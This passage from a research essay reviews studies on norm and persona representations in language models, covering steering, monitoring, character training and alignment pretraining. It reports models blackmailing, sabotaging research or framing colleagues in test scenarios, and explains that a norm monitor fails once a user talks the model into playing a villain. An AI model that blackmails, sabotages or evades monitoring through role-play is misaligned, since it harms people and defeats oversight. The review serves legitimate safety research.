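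Gilg and colleagues found that the preference vector normally scored true statements about 1.9 standard deviations above false ones in Gemma. When a prompt turned Gemma into a compulsive liar, false statements scored higher by about the same amount. Perhaps a model playing a liar still represents what is true and changes only how much the speaker favours saying true things. But the two studies used different models and characters. An instruction to lie also reversed the text-encoding model's scores, so the wording of the prompt could explain part of the reversal.

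### The geometry of persona and moral directions

In the study of refusal, Reblitz-Richardson also measured how a persona direction relates to moral directions in OLMo-3. He computed the persona direction by taking the average activation on texts in an assistant's voice and subtracting the average on matched texts in a neutral voice. Its mean absolute cosine similarity with the directions for the moral foundations was 0.076 in the base model and 0.085 after post-training. Yet 0.51 of its length lay within the three-dimensional subspace spanned by the moral directions from three datasets of stories, fables and everyday judgements.

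The two figures measure different things. The first averages the overlaps with single directions, while the second combines the overlaps with a whole space. If $u$ is the persona direction and $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are perpendicular axes of the subspace, all of length 1, the length of $u$ within the subspace is

$$\lVert Pu \rVert = \sqrt{(u \cdot e_1)^2 + (u \cdot e_2)^2 + (u \cdot e_3)^2}$$

Three cosines of only 0.29 are enough to give 0.51. About 26% of the persona direction's squared length lies inside the subspace, and 74% lies outside it.

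The combination is only part of the explanation. Six perpendicular directions with a cosine of 0.08 each would give a combined length of only 0.20. Unless one foundation accounts for nearly all the overlap, the difference between the datasets must also matter. The stories and fables may share features with an assistant's voice that the sentences about foundations lack, such as a tendency to comment on conduct.

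The persona direction's overlap of 0.51 is large for this subspace. After post-training, the moral direction from each dataset had an overlap of 0.52 to 0.64 with the space spanned by the other two, while 95% of random directions with a similar spread had an overlap below about 0.27. The persona direction is therefore almost as close to the moral subspace as some moral directions, and the low cosines alone understate this closeness.

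A persona can reverse a norm's effect even when the directions representing them are perpendicular (a cosine of 0). Suppose one coordinate represents approval and another represents whether the speaker is kind (+1) or spiteful (−1). If later layers multiply the two, the same approval value encourages an act in one character and discourages it in the other.

Low cosines between probes are also weak evidence that they detect different things. The seven preference probes in Gilg and colleagues' study had a mean cosine of only 0.09 with one another, although they predicted one another's personas with a mean correlation of about 0.44. This can happen because activations vary much more along some directions than others. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, two probes with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ make predictions with a correlation of

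$$\frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

Suppose two probes each have 9% of their squared length along a shared direction, where activations have a variance of 100, and the rest along separate directions with a variance of 1. The cosine between the probes is 0.09, but their predictions have a correlation of 9/9.91, or about 0.91.

Removing the persona direction from OLMo-3 had little effect. It changed the decision on one of 100 harmful requests and reduced accuracy on moral questions from 74% to 73%. However, removing the refusal direction in the same way made the model refuse more often, so the results of this method are hard to interpret. The persona direction also contrasts an assistant's voice with a neutral one, and removing it does not turn the model into a different character. So we can't tell from these measurements whether norm readings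 would stay the same if the persona changed from the Assistant to Kross.

### What the model would have done anyway

A model given a persona may act as it would have without one. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by stopping 40 stories partway through and letting language models play the characters from there. Each character had a card describing its traits, relationships and goals. At 3,846 decisions, the researchers removed the card, kept the character's name, location and factual memories, and asked the same model to act again.

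Another model placed each action on a five-step scale: yielding, holding, pressing, opposing, or crossing a line through force, threats, theft or deception. It also judged which one or two steps the character's card supported. The main analysis used 2,824 decisions by characters whose interview answers matched their cards.

Without the card, the six models tested already chose an action it supported in 72–81% of decisions. Adding the card changed an unsupported action to a supported one in only 7–18%. When the action chosen without the card conflicted with the card, it was more often too cautious than too forceful. Only seven of the 240 simulated stories ended with a goal achieved, while 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict.

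When a card called for misconduct, the character engaged in it 80% of the time with the card and 66% without it. Default caution therefore limits the persona but falls far short of preventing misconduct. GPT-5.5 was the most restrained, engaging in misconduct 64% of the time when the card called for it.

The study probably underestimates what personas contribute, because the model without the card still received the story so far, including what the character had done under the card's influence. After several scenes of threats, a model can predict that another is likely. Some agreement on the scale could also be due to chance, because the cards called for pressing more than half the time. A model that usually presses would match many characters regardless of their values.

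The model's knowledge of a character, as measured in interviews, did not predict whether it acted like that character. For example, the character Isolde puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she affirmed this in every interview. Yet at one decision she backed away from the forceful act her character card called for, just as the model did without the card. Across characters, interview scores for traits had correlations between −0.22 and 0.09 with how often the card changed the model's actions. However, interview scores averaged around 90 out of 100, which left little variation for predicting behavior.

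Zhang and colleagues did not examine activations, so several explanations remain possible. Norm representations shared by all characters could restrain them, as the feature account predicts. The Assistant's caution could also carry over to other roles, which Marks and colleagues consider possible in their persona selection model.

### Whether the preferences are themselves role-play

A direction that predicts and controls choices might still represent only what a character wants. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, raises this objection to claims that language models have states that function like pleasure and displeasure. An actor can track an injured character's pain without being in pain. If a model has an internal state that varies with good and bad events, that state could function like pleasure or displeasure, but it could also be a belief about a character or a preference.

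A similar question applies to the preference vector, which Williams does not discuss. An actor who comes to believe a character wants the money will play a character who takes it. Steering might work the same way, by changing the model's estimate of what Kross wants.

One of the studies Williams examines makes this more plausible. Researchers at Anthropic found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model used one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's. It reused both sets for the Assistant, users and fictional characters, with no separate set for the Assistant.

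The objection matters less for explaining norm-following than for pleasure and pain, because the persona account already holds that the model acts on a character's tastes, whether or not they are also the model's own. It matters when someone treats the preference vector as the model's own standard of good and bad. One test would be to have the Assistant discuss Kross without playing him. If the vector then favoured harmful tasks whenever the text described Kross's wishes, it would track the wishes the model attributes to others as well as the speaker's.

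### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests one norm direction across many personas while measuring recognition and conduct separately. Such a test would use acts that people approve of and acts they disapprove of, matched for how common they are, and would repeat them in settings where people judge them differently.

The researchers would fit the direction on the Assistant's activations and then apply it to other characters, including a courteous one, a careless one and one who enjoys giving offence. They would ask each character whether most people present would approve of a remark, and separately let the character decide whether to make it. Measuring the direction without steering would show whether its readings stay the same across personas. Steering it towards approval with strength $\alpha$ would then give two slopes for each persona $p$:

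$$\log \frac{p(\text{"approve"})}{p(\text{"disapprove"})} = a_p + m_p\,\alpha, \qquad \log \frac{p(\text{says it})}{p(\text{stays silent})} = b_p + k_p\,\alpha$$

| What the direction represents | Recognition slope, $m_p$ | Conduct slope, $k_p$ |
|---|---|---|
| A norm that guides every character alike | Positive and similar in all | Positive and similar in all |
| A shared norm that each character uses differently | Positive and similar in all | Varies, and is negative for the character who enjoys giving offence |
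| The speaker's preference | Near zero | Positive in all |
| The character being played | Changes along with unrelated traits | Changes along with unrelated traits |

The first two rows correspond to the feature and combined accounts, and the last to the strict persona account. The third row is what researchers should expect if they have rediscovered the preference vector. They could test for this using tasks that a character dislikes for reasons unrelated to norms, such as a long calculation for the slacker. Raising a norm direction should not make the slacker any keener to do the calculation.

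Free-text answers and shuffled option letters would guard against steering that merely selects a letter. Each character should face the same prior conversation, written without that character's influence, to avoid the problem with the story worlds. The test should also include characters that fine-tuning has built into the model. The preference vector barely transferred to the sadist, which suggests that such characters may work differently from characters in a prompt.

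## What this means for aligning a model's values

Aligning a model means making it act reliably on good aims, and the three accounts suggest different ways to do that. If norms have their own representations, developers can monitor and strengthen those representations. If a model follows norms because the Assistant character would, developers should shape that character and keep it stable. If the combined account is right, developers need to check both the representations and the character, because a model could represent every norm and still play a character who breaks them.

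### Monitoring and steering

A norm monitor would read a direction in the model's activations during each conversation and raise an alarm when the model was about to do something people disapprove of. It would have to work for every character the model might play. The preference vector in Gemma doesn't work this way, since its reading of harmful exchanges reversed when the model played Damien Kross. A monitor built on it would fail when a user had talked the model into playing a villain.

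Steering has costs that researchers have measured. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to three post-trained models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to make fewer things up, to show less demographic bias, or to stop refusing harmful requests, and looked for changes across 18 datasets. If $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after steering, their two measures are

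$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d\,\in\,\text{target}} \frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{d\,\in\,\text{others}} (y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of target and other datasets. Raising a score from 90% to 92% closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so its effectiveness is 20%. The second measure counts improvements as well as losses.

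Side effects were largest for social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, and for normative judgement, which covered everyday morality and political opinions. In these two areas they exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and were about 5% in the other models, while side effects on reasoning stayed below 2%. The largest drop in a social behaviour was 76%. Steering against made-up answers moved one model's political views up to 28% to the left and another's up to 25% to the right.

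Some of this damage came from removing refusals, which an attacker would want but a developer would not. But steering Llama to stay faithful to its source text also made it more willing to answer harmful requests, more biased and worse at moral questions. This happened even when the researchers applied the vector only to prompts like those it was meant for, a precaution that usually reduced side effects. They did not steer politeness or any other social norm, but steering seems to disturb most easily the social conduct that a norm direction is supposed to protect.

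### Steering against bias

Siu and colleagues never exceeded 20% effectiveness against bias, partly because their models already scored well. Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, had more success with an older model, Mistral 7B. They computed a separate vector for each of eight kinds of bias, including age, race and religion, from 300 pairs of more and less stereotyped answers. In a typical question, police stop a car carrying David Li and Timothy Schneider, and the model has to identify the driver. Without steering, it chose David Li; with steering, it responded that it couldn't answer.

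The table gives averages over the kinds of bias in each test. BBQ supplied the training pairs, and MMLU measures general knowledge.

| Method | BBQ | CLEAR-Bias | StereoSet | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 68.5 | 70.6 | 50.7 |
| An instruction to be fair | 61.1 | 73.7 | 67.3 | 34.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 58.4 | 70.7 | 79.4 | 27.3 |
| Steering | 65.0 | 76.8 | 71.6 | 46.8 |

By the formula from *SteeringSafety*, steering was about 27% effective on BBQ. Part of the gain could come from the model saying "can't answer" more often, which is correct for half of the BBQ questions. But the model also improved on CLEAR-Bias, where it often has to pick one of two groups, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Steering did worst on religion, where it improved BBQ results less than the simple instruction did and lowered the StereoSet score.

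Steering lowered the model's general-knowledge score by 3.9 points, far less than the alternatives did, but this comparison exaggerates steering's advantage. The fine-tuned model scored 27.3, close to the 25 expected from guessing, so the fine-tuning had evidently gone wrong. A more careful run might have kept most of the model's knowledge.

### A dial for moral reasoning

A narrower intervention might do less damage. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) tried to control whether a model reasons from consequences (utilitarianism) or from duties (deontology). They looked for layers where the same attention heads carry information about both theories but different MLP units respond to each. They then blocked the shared heads' output to the units for the unwanted theory and left the rest of the network alone.

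Researchers tested three chat models on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The table shows the probability of the label "utilitarian" relative to "deontological" when a model named its perspective.

| Model | No intervention | Duty units blocked | Consequence units blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 58% | 89% | 16% |

The method worked as intended in Llama and Yi, but in Vicuna, blocking the duty units made the model less utilitarian instead of more.

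Yuan and colleagues also built a dial. The user chooses weights $\alpha_U$ and $\alpha_D$ that add up to 1, and the method makes the smallest change to the activation that gives its projections onto a utilitarian direction $u$ and a deontological direction $d$ the right balance:

$$h \leftarrow h + \frac{\tfrac{1}{k}\log(\alpha_D/\alpha_U) - a \cdot h}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\,a, \qquad a = d - u$$

Here $k$ is a fixed scale. With equal weights the logarithm is 0, and the change makes the two projections equal. This improves on ordinary steering, where nobody knows beforehand what a strength of 2 will do. Across eleven settings, Llama's average probability for the utilitarian label differed from the requested weight by about 2 percentage points, compared with 15 when the researchers put the weights in the prompt. The models mostly kept their general abilities, though Vicuna's and Yi's dropped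 notably when the utilitarian weight was very low.

The intervention could change the label more than the reasoning, because the researchers chose the MLP units by how well they matched the words for the two theories, and then measured the probability of those words. Gao and colleagues' steering similarly changed the option letter more than the judgement. Yuan and colleagues report that a human evaluation supports their method. A stronger test would leave out the labels and measure whether the model's verdicts change in dilemmas where the two theories imply different ones.

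### Steering during training

Steering normally has to stay switched on. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, used it only during fine-tuning, so that any benefit had to end up in the model's parameters. For each training question $i$, they computed

$$\delta_i = \bar h(\text{reference answer}) - \bar h(\text{model's own answer})$$

at a middle layer, averaging over the words of each answer. While the model learned to predict the reference answer, they rotated its activations slightly towards $\delta_i$.

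This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on competition mathematics from 43.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 47.4%. On school mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 59.1% to 64.1%, while random directions lowered its score to 54.8%. The largest gains, up to 12%, came when a model learned from a teacher that reasons at length. But the smaller Qwen model got slightly worse at programming, and Llama-3.2-3B barely improved until the researchers changed the layer. Adding a vector again after training removed the gain.

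Chen and colleagues tested their method on mathematics, code and other reasoning, but not on norms. A developer could try the same method with courteous replies as the reference answers. One risk is that the vector would make the model's replies courteous during training, so the parameters would change less. That evidently didn't happen with arithmetic, but a vector can add a courteous tone more easily than it can add a correct proof.

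### Training a character

Marks and colleagues give different advice, based on their persona selection model. They say developers should ask what each trained behaviour implies about the Assistant's character, and should give models better examples of artificial minds than HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They also worry that longer post-training could make future models less like personas, and that this advice would then matter less.

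Companies already train their assistants' characters, but publish few details. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) developed the public method that Sturgeon and colleagues later used, and tested it on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a loving one and a sarcastic one. Each model learned to prefer answers from a larger model. It then trained on 12,000 texts it had written itself, in which it described itself or talked with a copy of itself.

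To test how stable the characters were, the researchers had the original model write the first reply in a conversation and the trained model write the second. They then used a classifier to identify the character. It scored 0.86 to 0.95 out of 1 after the full training, and 0.66 to 0.84 when the training left out the self-written texts. In a separate comparison, a judge model rated the trained models' answers more coherent than steered ones 78 to 94% of the time. For the benevolent characters, most losses on ability tests were under four points.

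The classifier mainly recognises speaking style. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, casual and poetic versions of Llama all redirected the user, each in its own tone. The training also worked for a character who hides harmful advice behind a helpful manner, so a stable character helps only if its values are good.

### Stories about well-behaved machines

Developers can intervene earlier, by changing the text from which a model learns what AI systems are like. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the material about AI. They added stories, articles and lectures, which made up about 1% of the training text. They then had the models choose between a good and a bad action in scenarios about deception, power-seeking and similar risks.

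| Material about AI | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Training on good examples helped more than removing bad ones, and the advantage remained after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. However, the model trained on good examples scored 2 to 4 points lower on ability tests, and the examples did not prevent emergent misalignment.

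A two-way choice in a short scenario is an easy test, however, and OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports much weaker results on harder ones. The researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, then trained it in reasoning but not in safety. The good examples still helped on the multiple-choice questions. In most tests of realistic conversation, models trained on documents about good AIs and models trained on documents about bad ones behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. In tests where the model worked as an agent, the three did not differ significantly on average. Both kinds of document may have made the risks more salient, however the stories ended, which would count against the idea that the model imitates the AIs it is shown.

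### Giving reasons

Anthropic had better results with text about a particular character. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a Claude model in scenarios where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, a written statement of its intended character, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

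They also compared ways of teaching good conduct through examples.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct, average of three scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice dataset worked best, although it was only a tenth the size of the others and the model in it never faced the temptation itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

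The persona account would predict this transfer from advice to action, since someone who gives thoughtful advice about temptation probably resists it too. The transfer also fits the combined account, if explaining a norm strengthens the link between recognising it and acting on it. The feature account less easily explains why Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the temptation was the same.

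Reasons also affect what a model learns from an ambiguous example. In a toy example from *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different statements of their values, then gave both identical fine-tuning that taught them the same preferences among cheeses. The model trained on statements that it valued affordability became more favourable to affordable things in general, and the one trained on statements that it valued America became more pro-American. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a follow-up with Gemini 3 Flash, reports that fine-tuning on conversations instilled positive traits that also appeared in unfamiliar situations.

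### Why a knowledge test is not enough

Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may learn to recite its constitution without internalising it. In their experiments, models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from conversations. However, a high recall score would not show how a model behaves when it has something to gain.

In a hypothetical example, a model recognises a norm in 95 of 100 situations but breaks it in 20, including the 5 where it doesn't recognise it. Perfect recognition would prevent at most those 5 breaches, yet the model would score 95% on a knowledge test, which would suggest that little was left to fix. Developers need to measure recognition and conduct in the same situations, and to repeat the test with other names and characters.

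Some developers already test their models' conduct against a written standard. OpenAI found that compliance with its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, was 72% for GPT-4o and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Some of the gap exists because the Spec changed after OpenAI trained GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%, so the improvement did not continue with every release.

### Whether norms are the right target

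A model could follow every norm around it and still do wrong, as Leibo and colleagues accept in their theory of appropriateness. For example, people once considered slavery appropriate, and norms against talking politics can hide how many people oppose an authoritarian government. Leibo and colleagues also cite evidence that women volunteer for unrewarding tasks at work, and are asked to, more often than men. An assistant that followed this norm when assigning office chores would repeat an injustice.

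*Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues against giving a model good values and letting it overrule norms that conflict with them, because people don't agree on which values are good and may never do so. It rejects the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would converge on a single ethics. In its view, people who disagree about religion or fairness can share a city because they have traffic laws, courts and habits of compromise. Someone who loses a case may think the judge was wrong and still accept the ruling. The paper therefore recommends that developers fit AI systems to their context, let communities customise them, keep adapting them, and divide control among many institutions.

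The people we see disagreeing about morality have limited time and information, so their disagreement is weaker evidence than it seems that people without those limits would still disagree. But the practical argument doesn't depend on whether they would. A developer who believes in moral truths may be unsure which moral claims are true, and a mistake in one widely used model would reach millions of people, far more than a mistaken individual would.

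Slavery is the harder case for the theory. Slave societies also had courts and compromises, which kept the peace among people with power. Asking how people can live together gives us grounds to condemn such a society only if we count the enslaved among those people, and its norms excluded them. Leibo and colleagues allow for widely shared condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes, which they regard as principles people defend for practical reasons. That gives a model grounds to refuse where such principles are established, but it offers much less support to someone arguing with a community that rejects them. The theory therefore seems to need at least the commitment that everyone affected counts, whether or not the community approves.

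A model can also depart from norms too readily. Models tend to judge by the customs of English-speaking countries, so one that overrode every norm it judged wrong would often override harmless customs from other places. How a model departs from a norm also matters, because people can argue with a model that openly declines to help, or go elsewhere, but they can't respond to sabotage they don't know about.

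Learning the reason for a norm can help a model identify when to set it aside. In many workplaces it is rude to ask what a colleague earns, because the answer may embarrass someone. But when employees suspect that their employer pays women less, not discussing pay protects the employer. A model that had learned only to avoid the topic would change the subject, but if it had also learned the reason, it could help the employees compare their pay.
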